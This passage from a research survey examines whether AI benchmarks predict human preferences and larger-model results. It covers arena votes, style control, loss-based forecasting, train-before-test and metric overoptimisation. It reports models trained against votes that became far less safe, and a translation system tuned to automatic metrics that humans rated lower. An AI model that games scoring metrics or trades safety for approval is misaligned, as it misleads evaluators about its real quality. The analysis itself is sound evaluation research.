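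Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations between benchmarks and human categories, but three is the most that four models can produce. In another test, they fitted a regression to three models' benchmark scores and used it to predict the fourth model's human ratings. Most predictions were close, but predictions based on model size alone would probably have been close too. The researchers warn against reading too much into such a small sample.

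### Ten models of the same size

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models of the same size. Ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same 30-billion-parameter base model into a chat assistant. Visitors to a voting site like LMArena then compared the assistants, and 1,291 of their votes passed quality checks. The researchers also measured the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own chat version of it on 12 benchmarks, and calculated the share of each gap that an agent's model had closed. They used the median of the 12 shares as the model's overall benchmark result.

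This result had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. The median length of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.78, so answer length was at least as good a guide to the ratings as 12 benchmarks. Individual benchmarks varied widely.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | chat answers, graded by an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | chat answers, graded by an LLM judge | 0.85 |
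| SciCode | scientific programming | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | competition maths | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | competition maths | −0.30 |

With ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so the two maths results are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one.

Learning to reason at length can raise a model's benchmark score but lower its rank among voters, as happened with the model trained by Muse Spark 1.3. It scored 66.7% on AIME, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's version, which ran with its reasoning switched off, but voters ranked it eighth of ten. In 8.6% of its answers on the voting site, the reasoning used up the whole limit, so the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

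Scoring rules also weaken the relationship between benchmark scores and human preferences. The model trained by Step 5 Preview left out the required "Answer: X" line in 1,504 of 1,584 responses to GPQA Diamond and scored 2.3%. A person reading those responses could still have found many of the answers.

Each agent then had three more days to improve its model using the votes. In the next round of voting, the correlation between benchmarks and ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30 (both figures use ratings adjusted for style, as explained below). With only ten models, this drop could easily be chance, and the ratings were also closer together than before. For a developer, it matters more whether the models that improved on benchmarks also gained in the ratings. The correlation between the two changes was −0.19, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.73 to 0.50. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash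 had the largest rating gain in the study, 172 points relative to NVIDIA's version, but closed only 4 percentage points more of the benchmark gap.

### Other languages and spoken conversation

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,890 votes from about 1,680 Basque speakers. Most of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained on different combinations of Basque text and English or Basque instructions. Average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with the votes at more than 0.80. The benchmarks that matched the votes most closely were written in Basque rather than translated from English. English benchmarks had a positive but non-significant correlation on average, and Spanish ones had none. Some English and Spanish benchmarks had large negative correlations because training on Basque often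 made a model worse in those languages.

The correlation for Basque is high partly because of one large difference: some models had learned the language properly and others hadn't. Smaller differences were harder to detect. Adding instruction data to one group of models raised their arena ratings by nearly 100 points, enough to win an expected 64% of votes against the versions without it, but hardly changed their benchmark scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o on all nine benchmarks reported for both, but GPT-4o's arena rating was 35 points higher.

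In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) had people compare 12 models' answers to 57 open-ended questions. Scores on Estonian school exams predicted these preferences best, and ROUGE-L scores on news summaries predicted them worst. Gemma 2 9B, the model people liked least, had a slightly higher ROUGE-L score than GPT-4o. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the same answers, its results matched the human results better than any benchmark did (0.94).

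Lillepalu and Alumäe also cite studies of other languages in which local benchmarks correlated better with human judgement than translated ones. For Chinese, the correlations were 0.68 for a local benchmark and 0.47 to 0.49 for translations. For Korean, they were 0.94 (local) and 0.86 (translated).

In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), participants had 776 ten-minute conversations with seven voice assistants and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The models' average scores on 40 audio tasks had a correlation of 0.851 with satisfaction. The table uses Fisher's formula to show how uncertain such correlations are.

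| Benchmark and people's judgements | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 12 benchmarks, chat votes | 10 | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| Estonian exams, votes | 12 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.96 |
| Estonian news summaries, votes | 12 | 0.44 | −0.18 to 0.81 |
| Audio tasks, satisfaction | 7 | 0.85 | 0.27 to 0.98 |

The intervals overlap too much for these studies to show which kind of benchmark predicts preferences best. In the audio study, participants gave reasons for their ratings, which help explain the gap. Among dissatisfied users, 42.8% complained of robotic speech and 17.2% of long-winded answers, but only 8.7% of poor speech recognition. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni had the same benchmark score, 0.575, but average satisfaction ratings of 4.98 and 4.21.

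Gan and colleagues then weighted the benchmark questions to predict satisfaction and reached a correlation of 0.978. They acknowledge that this figure is too optimistic. In each test they fitted the weights to six models and calculated the correlation over all seven, so only one of the seven predictions was for a model not used in the fitting.

### Length and formatting

In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters may have liked the extra information or been impressed by length itself.

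Style control tries to separate a model's strength from the look of its answers. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

The *z* values describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, list items and bold text. For length, the program divides the difference between the two token counts by their sum, so 300 tokens against 100 gives 200 / 400 = 0.5. It then rescales this number by its typical spread over all comparisons. The γ values measure how much each feature sways voters, and the program estimates both γ and the strengths θ from the votes. The adjusted rating predicts how a model would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting.

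LMArena, now called Arena.ai, has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025. Its published coefficient for length, from 2024, was 0.249, so if two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes. Lists, headers and bold text had much smaller effects. In the first round of Huang and colleagues' study, lists and bold text seemed to matter more than length, but in the second round length mattered most and bold text not at all. Long answers tend to have more formatting, so the effects are hard to separate with about a thousand votes.

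The adjustment can change a ranking. NVIDIA's chat version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 to 1,161 before the adjustment, but the two were nearly level after it, at 1,094 and 1,095.

Adjusting a rating for style doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. If a model writes longer answers because it includes useful details, style control removes some of the credit it deserves. It also doesn't correct for other features of style, such as flattery or a confident tone. Even after the adjustment, median answer length correlated with the ratings at 0.72. Either the models that wrote more were also better, or the adjustment was incomplete, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

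### Benchmarks built to match an arena

Several benchmarks are designed to reproduce arena rankings without voters. In AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent, a version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of wins. The length-controlled version adjusts this share for differences in answer length. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 harder, more technical prompts. MixEval matches real user queries with similar questions with known answers from existing benchmarks, so it doesn't require judging open-ended answers.

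*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compares these benchmarks and IFEval with the arena ranking of 23 models in April 2025. In IFEval, a program checks whether a model followed instructions about things like format. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Benchmark | What determines the score | Ranking from raw votes | Style-controlled ranking |
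|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | LLM judge | 0.936 | 0.905 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | LLM judge | 0.815 | 0.746 |
| MixEval (hard subset) | known answers | 0.727 | 0.816 |
| IFEval (loose grading) | program | 0.893 | 0.919 |

The benchmarks with an LLM judge match the raw votes better, and the other two match the style-controlled ranking better. One would expect this if judges and voters like the same features of style, though the differences are small for a sample of 23 models. IFEval did about as well as the benchmarks designed for the purpose and has no judge-model fees, whereas Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model.

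The benchmarks designed to match the arena all had lower correlations than their developers had reported at release, with the largest drops for AlpacaEval and MixEval. Liu and colleagues suspect that the newer, stronger models are harder to rank, and their published scores support this. Among the ten highest-ranked of the 23 models, the correlation with the style-controlled ranking is only about 0.34 for Arena-Hard, 0.49 for MixEval and 0.16 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. These estimates have a wide margin of error because they cover only ten models, but a developer choosing between two leading models still can't rely on the correlation of 0.905, which is high largely because the list includes weak models.

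*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) also tested the Arena-Hard method and found weaker agreement with people. Rankings based on a single fixed opponent had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with the human arena ranking, which means they ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. Their correlation with the judge's own ranking, when it compared all the models with each other, was 0.90. Using one opponent therefore changes the judge's ranking little, and most of the disagreement with people probably comes from the judge or the prompts. But Arena-Hard did well on the ten models of *RSI Arena*, so its accuracy seems to depend on which models it compares.

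Matching the order of models is also easier than matching the gaps between them. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automatic test of AI research agents, had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with human votes on six models, the value produced by swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking. The Pearson correlation was only 0.74, so the test was less accurate about how far one model was ahead of another.

Liu and colleagues propose a benchmark that shows a model 2,671 pairs of existing answers and measures how often it prefers the same one as a strong judge. The model doesn't write any answers itself, but models that are good at recognising preferred answers tend to be good at writing them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, the benchmark's correlation with the arena was 0.885, and averaging its ranking with IFEval's raised this to 0.946. A developer could inflate a model's score by training it specifically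 as a judge.

### Who votes, and on what

An arena rating is an average over the people who voted and the questions they asked. In *RSI Arena*, voters came from a language-model conference and the internet. Of the questions that could be sorted by topic, 18% asked for analysis, 15% for an explanation and only 8% for code. With that mix, a model that beat a rival in 30% of votes on code and 55% on everything else would win 53% overall, and a software company that chose it for its overall score would get the worse model for its programmers. Fewer than 7% of the comparisons had follow-up questions, so the ratings are also weak evidence of how models handle long conversations.

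Maimon and colleagues found that, across 13 models, the average of their eight skill scores tracked arena ratings, but scores on some individual skills did not. They attribute this to the small number of arena prompts that require those skills.

Voters probably differ from each other as well. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Garbacea and colleagues, who estimated a separate ranking for each of 115 arena voters. On average, these rankings correlated with the overall one at only 0.04 under the Bradley–Terry model, but at 0.43 with Elo updates. The voters' tastes were the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the method. One person's votes cover few pairs of models, and Bradley–Terry can give extreme strengths to a model that has won or lost its only comparison. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the overall ranking is useless to most individuals, and neither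 figure measures how much their tastes differ.

How voters are recruited affects the quality of their votes too. Sainz and colleagues offered prizes for activity and had to ban some people who voted carelessly to win them. Some companies have privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best, according to research cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

### When preference is the target and when it is a proxy

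For some decisions, such as choosing the tone of a chat assistant or the voice of a spoken one, the developer wants to know what users prefer, and a benchmark is useful only as far as it predicts that preference. Users' taste for lists or long answers is then part of what the developer wants to measure, so raw votes may be more relevant than style-controlled ones, provided that the voters resemble the developer's users.

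For other decisions, a vote is itself a proxy. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of two plausible answers is correct, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people notice fewer errors in confident answers. If the goal is to measure mathematical ability, AIME's correlation of 0.10 with votes is a reason to distrust the votes rather than discard AIME.

Votes are an especially weak proxy for safety, because the person voting may be the one who benefits from a harmful answer. The model trained by Grok 4.7 had the second-highest style-controlled rating of the ten agents' models in the first round, but it refused only 63% of harmful requests on the StrongREJECT benchmark, compared with 99% for NVIDIA's version. Between the two rounds, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version, and its score for harmful help rose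 from 2.6 to 24.5. These results show that a model can gain votes while becoming much less safe. They don't show that pleasing voters makes a model dangerous, because none of the agents had instructions about safety.

Voters may also prefer the answer that helps them less, since they choose right after reading and may learn only weeks later whether the advice was good. Votes are better evidence of correctness when voters can check the answers first, as programmers can by running the code.

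## Training experiments: can loss or small models predict benchmark scores?

Controlled training experiments can help show why benchmarks agree, which tables of public scores can't, because researchers train many models themselves and change one thing at a time, such as size or training data. They can then test whether a cheap measurement, such as a model's loss or a small model's score, predicts a large model's benchmark scores. Developers have to base many decisions on such measurements because a full training run can cost millions of dollars.

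### From compute to loss to accuracy

Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute, which is roughly six operations per parameter for every training token. A common method uses this to predict accuracy in two steps. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a version equivalent to

loss = *A* / *C*^α + *E*
accuracy = *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(loss − *L*₀))) + *b*

Here *C* is compute, *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and *b* is the accuracy of guessing. *L*₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and its ceiling, and *k* measures how steeply accuracy rises there. A developer estimates all the constants from small runs, then puts in the large run's compute.

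The next table uses invented constants (*A* = 2, α = 0.1, *E* = 1, *a* = 0.75, *k* = 5, *L*₀ = 2.2, *b* = 0.25) for a benchmark with four answer options.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 2.59 | 2.26 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Accuracy | 26% | 34% | 57% | 80% | 91% |

Loss falls a little less at each step. Accuracy is close to chance at first, then rises by more than 20 points twice in a row. A developer who had trained only the two smallest models could predict the next model's loss fairly well but would have little basis for predicting its accuracy.

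The scoring rule can make the rise even steeper. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and is marked correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with a probability of 50% scores 0.1%. At 70% per token it scores 3%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar threshold on each question. If a wrong option's probability stays at 40%, the score doesn't change when the right option's probability rises from 10% to 30%.

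Researchers use "emergent" to describe abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. Measuring probabilities instead of accuracy makes some of these jumps disappear, but not all.

### Runs in which accuracy is predictable

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on either repeated passes over the same text or paraphrases of it. For each task, all the runs fell on a single curve of accuracy against loss, so knowing a model's size and training strategy added little to predicting its accuracy from its loss.

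Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 runs at Apple. Loss and similar measures again followed accuracy closely. But the researchers got better forecasts by skipping loss and predicting accuracy *Q* directly from compute:

−ln *Q* = *A* / *C*^α.

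For multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. If α is 0.2, a model that scores 5% would reach 15%, 30%, 47% and 62% with successive tenfold increases in compute. The formula can therefore also describe a slow start followed by a rapid rise.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted both methods to smaller runs and tested them on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The direct formula was wrong by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the two-step method by 4.4 to 4.7. They attribute the difference to compounding errors. In the invented table, for example, predicting a loss of 2.10 instead of 2.00 would lower the predicted accuracy from 80% to 72%.

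The direct formula becomes reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. The researchers left out runs that scored within five points of chance when fitting it. The formula also holds only for a fixed mixture of training data. Models trained solely on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed near chance on code and maths.

### Runs in which it is not

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier set of training runs. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, accuracy fell as loss improved, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

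The result also depends on the text used to measure loss. Models trained on different data need a common test text, because their training losses aren't comparable. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another text collection, had the same relationship between loss and accuracy on HellaSwag. When they measured loss on program code, training on C4 looked much better. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same change of test text reversed which training data looked better.

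Small differences in set-up can also matter. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of runs but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. Accuracy on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of runs because the models' losses were too similar, another case of range restriction.

Loss may still be useful for the other 61% of tasks. Scores that rise suddenly still improve as loss falls, although a developer with only small models can't tell when the rise will come. The 46 tasks include many less common ones, whereas Krajewski and colleagues tested 12 popular benchmarks with one training recipe. A developer would therefore have to check the relationship between loss and score for each task and set-up before relying on it.

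One possible reason for the failures is that models with the same average loss can differ in how well they predict particular kinds of text, such as code or news. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the two-step method assumes the average loss is enough to predict performance on every task. The paper instead uses a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its probabilities for individual tokens and its earlier scores.

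### Small models are harder to tune

Sometimes the small models are badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied how loss depends on hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how much each step changes the model). They fitted a curve to the losses of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, no curve was visible. With 64, the curve was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

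Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of including a good combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. If a developer compares two designs with four tries each on tiny models, one may win only because its tries happened to include better settings. Developers can run more tries at this size, since the smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

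The researchers infer ability from loss, relying on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even with different architectures. This finding supports using loss to compare model designs, but not training datasets.

### DataDecide: choosing training data with small models

Ai2 built DataDecide to test such choices of training data. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, three with different random seeds for each combination of 25 corpora (collections of text) and 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They ranked the corpora by the average accuracy of the billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, then counted how many of the 300 pairs of corpora were in the same order when ranked using models of a smaller size.

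Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of the 300 pairs of corpora correctly and got about 60 wrong. Each model saw 100 tokens per parameter, so training compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run uses roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. Testing all 25 corpora at the smaller size would take a bit more than half the compute of one billion-parameter run.

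Eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, including the two-step method, did no better than ranking corpora at one small size with the same compute. Extrapolation should in principle have an advantage, because a ranking at one small size can't show that one corpus will overtake another in larger models. Such crossovers seemed frequent in the data, but the researchers couldn't easily tell them from noise.

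At small sizes, probabilities were as good as accuracy or better for choosing a corpus. The researchers compared several measures:

| Measure | What it averages over the questions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | whether the right option is the most probable |
| Correct probability | the right option's probability |
| Total probability | the combined probability of all options, right and wrong |
| Normalised correct probability | the right option's share of the total |
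| Margin | the right option's probability minus that of the strongest wrong one |

Correct probability and total probability worked best in small models, with a clear advantage on five of the ten benchmarks. With such measures, small models could predict the better corpus more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two code benchmarks, using 0.01% of the target model's compute. Close to the full model size, accuracy and the measures that penalise wrong answers worked better.

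Magnusson and colleagues suggest that total probability works because it reflects whether the model has read relevant text. That helps in choosing a corpus, but it can't be used to tell whether a model knows the answers, since it rises even when the model becomes more confident in wrong ones.

Some benchmarks remained hard to predict. Small models could rank corpora for ARC Easy with about 100,000 times less compute than the large models, but for BoolQ they were little better than chance until they used nearly as much compute as the large models. A benchmark is easier to predict if repeated runs give similar scores or if the corpora lead to very different ones. On two maths benchmarks, no measure of the small models predicted the large models' accuracy much better than chance. Predictions were right more than 80% of the time only when the researchers also replaced the large models' accuracy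 with correct probability. This changes what is being predicted, so a developer who wants a model that solves maths problems would still have to show that a higher correct probability leads to more correct solutions.

How well small models predict large models' rankings of data recipes also depends on the learning rate. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared the two sets of rankings in more than 20,000 runs. At standard learning rates, their Spearman correlation was below 0.75 for all three small architectures. At much lower rates, it was above 0.92.

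### Scoring how well a model follows an expert

A small model that can't solve a problem may still assign fairly high probability to the steps of a correct solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give a model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger language model, and record the model's predictions at every token. The tested model doesn't have to write anything. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable, with more weight on common tokens.

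On the DataDecide corpora, this measure put more than 85% of pairs in the right order using models with 4 million parameters, at about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking the corpora equally well by small models' benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times more compute. However, this measure was the best of the 80 that the researchers tested on these same corpora, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

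They also ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on six difficult benchmarks. Loss on web text had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36 with accuracy. The best single measure, chosen on other benchmarks, reached 0.54, and a weighted combination reached 0.81. The researchers chose the weights using known scores on four benchmarks and tested the combination on the other two. Since benchmarks tend to agree, part of this success may come from learning which models are strong in general.

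The advantage is less consistent within a single training run. Patel and colleagues predicted a seven-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on ten benchmarks from the early stages of its training, with the final point about 18 times further into training. The typical error was 2.4 points with their measures and 5.9 with loss, but loss or compute alone gave a better prediction on five of the ten benchmarks.

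### Train-before-test

Loss may rank models from different families poorly because their developers trained them on different data, some of it close to the benchmark questions. Suppose one model gets 80% of the answers right but uses the required format only 60% of the time, while another gets 60% right and uses the format 95% of the time. If only right answers in the required format count, and correctness and format are independent, the first scores 48% and the second 57%. After brief training on similar questions, both might use the format 98% of the time, and would then score 78% and 59%.

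Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed correcting for such differences by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing it. When they did this, apparently emergent abilities largely vanished, including some that the choice of metric could not explain.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. For each of the 1,464 model-benchmark pairs, they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training questions and scored it on separate test questions.

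| | Tested directly | Fine-tuned first |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ between benchmarks, average | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between Natural Questions Open and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| τ between two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| τ between perplexity and benchmarks, average | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, an average τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks disagree on the order of 24% of model pairs on average, and 0.76 means 12%. Preparing the models equally therefore removed about half of the disagreement. This fits Zeng and Papailiopoulos's suggestion that training choices partly explain the second factor in public scores.

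For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, perplexity on new text before any fine-tuning already predicted the fine-tuned rankings well (τ = 0.78). The differences between these models therefore existed before fine-tuning, which is evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning created the agreement because some models learn faster from examples. The correlation was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models, because instruction tuning tends to raise both benchmark scores and perplexity.

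The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and their position on the first component rose with training compute, so agreement could be lower among models of similar strength. The experiment also does not show whether the scores reflect one ability or many separate ones.

The right test also depends on what the developer plans to do. A developer who will fine-tune a model for a new task needs to know how well it can perform after fine-tuning, while one who will use it unchanged needs its score without fine-tuning. Outsiders can't easily fine-tune many commercial models, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

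Even when training data exist, the choice of data affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They train the model on that question, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's own attempts.

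Before practising the task, specialised versions of a seven-billion-parameter maths model scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. After practice through a form of reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on a stronger model's solutions kept a lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But some of the specialised versions were also produced with reinforcement learning, so the practice may have taught the base model some of the same skills.

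### Do rankings travel better than scores?

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both train-before-test studies, argues more generally in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but model rankings often do. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The best evidence comes from image recognition. *ImageNot* (2024) built a dataset as large as the ImageNet benchmark but deliberately different from it, with 1,000 other categories and images chosen by their web captions alone. The main architectures from the ImageNet era, trained from scratch on the new images, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This experiment controls the training data, which a comparison of finished language models can't do.

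Hardt concedes that this stability doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many language tasks. Suppose a leaderboard counts how many opponents each model beats on two tests. Model A beats B on one test and B beats A on the other, so they are tied. If a weaker model C then loses to both on the first test and finishes between B and A on the second, B has three wins and A has two, although neither model has changed. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. Train-before-test is one proposed fix, and *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, it would also lead competing developers to a stable outcome in which the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

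*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) objects that a benchmark result alone supports conclusions only about that benchmark, and that wider claims need further assumptions. Applying a ranking to a new task, for example, assumes that the task rewards the same differences between models. This assumption can fail even in image recognition, where models with higher ImageNet accuracy are not consistently better on some other datasets. Like arena ratings, a ranking that does hold on the new task still can't show whether the best model is good enough for a given use.

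## What happens when a system is optimised for the metric

At the 2025 translation competition, Shy-hunyuan-MT, from Tencent's Hunyuan team, had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair. People rated its translations in 16 pairs, and it shared first place in only two, English–Italian and English–Korean. Its developers had trained it to score well on two metrics, and the automatic ranking used metrics closely related to both. The match between those metrics' scores and human ratings for earlier systems was a poor guide to their accuracy on this one.

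The table shows some results from *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in every row.

| English into | Place by human ratings | Its human score | Best machine translation's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
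| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system, and the metrics mostly exaggerated a real strength. In ten language pairs, human raters placed it first or tied for first among open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Egyptian Arabic and Maasai are special cases. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and the organisers ranked the Maasai systems by chrF++ alone. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first there on chrF++ but sixth with raters, so training on other metrics can't be the direct cause of that gap.

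### How a metric gets into a system

The simplest way to optimise for a metric is re-ranking, where the system scores its candidate translations with a metric that needs no reference and outputs the one with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses a metric that needs a reference, and treats the candidates as references for each other. Suppose the metric gives 80 for candidates A and B, 70 for A and C, and 50 for B and C. The averages are then 75 for A, 65 for B and 60 for C, so the system outputs A. The reasoning is that a translation similar to most of the others is less likely to contain an unusual mistake.

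A developer can also train on the metric. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several translations of a text, the metric scores them, and training makes the ones with above-average scores more likely. The metrics were XCOMET-XXL and the LLM judge GEMBA, running on DeepSeek V3. The organisers' ranking included a smaller XCOMET model and the GEMBA prompt running on two other language models.

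Before the human results were available, Kocmi and colleagues warned that the automatic ranking might favour systems that use re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding. One entry, Laniqo, used both with a fine-tuned EuroLLM-9B. On the organisers' combined automatic scale, where 1 is best, Laniqo got 7.6 for English–Italian, Claude 4 got 8.4 and the ordinary EuroLLM-9B got 15.2. Raters gave Laniqo 53.4 points, Claude 4 72.1 and EuroLLM-9B 56.6. Laniqo was about half as far from the top of the automatic scale as the ordinary EuroLLM-9B, but raters judged its translations slightly worse.

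Other adapted systems did better. CommandA-WMT, which was adapted for translation, had better automatic scores than the ordinary Command A in all eight language pairs where people rated both. Human ratings clearly favoured the adapted version in three pairs and the ordinary one in two, with no clear difference in the other three. Direct Quality Optimization, also described in *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, trains a translation model on the preferences of a quality metric. Human evaluation confirmed that the model's translations improved.

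### Agreement without the tuned systems

If a metric overrates some systems, its scores across the whole set will agree less well with human judgement. To see how much this had affected the 2025 results, Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level test with only the systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to a metric. These were mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

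| System-level agreement (SPA) | All systems | Without tuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| sentinel-cand (reads only the translation) | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

With all systems included, COMET-22 trailed chrF by 0.080. Without the tuned systems, it trailed by 0.016, so tuning accounts for about four fifths of the gap. Removing systems also changes the test in other ways, but if the test had simply become easier, chrF and GPT-4.1 should have improved too.

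Scores on MetricX-25 improved even though few if any teams could have tuned their systems to it, because it was new that year. Scores on the output-only sentinel improved even more. A plausible explanation is that tuning to any one of several metrics trained on the same human ratings gives translations some surface quality that improves their scores on all of them.

Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to compare versions of a system using any metric that played a part in training it.

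In 2025, the WMT organisers used automatic scores to choose which systems humans would rate. They took the eight best open systems of limited size, then filled the remaining places in order of score. A system tuned to the metric could therefore take the place of a better one, which raters would never see. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) promised human evaluation for every system, with no selection by automatic metrics. WMT (2026) made exceptions for obviously broken systems and, if there were too many entries, for the weakest large or closed systems. It also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking.

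In the 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reproduces, COMET-22 was still behind chrF at system level (0.862 against 0.890), and the best LLM judges reached about 0.92. These figures cover eight language pairs and include tuned systems, so they don't show whether tuning was again the reason COMET-22 was behind.

### How far optimisation can go before quality falls

Competition entries differ in too many ways to show how much optimisation is too much. The best-known controlled experiment is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They needed far more ratings than people could supply, so they replaced human raters with a reward model, a network that scores answers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled pairs of answers. The researchers used those labels to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised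 a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score of its answers.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one, as in re-ranking. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the model itself. To put both on one scale, the researchers measured how far the optimised model's outputs had moved from the original model's. The measure is KL divergence, the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the optimised model's outputs. For best-of-*n*, they calculated it as

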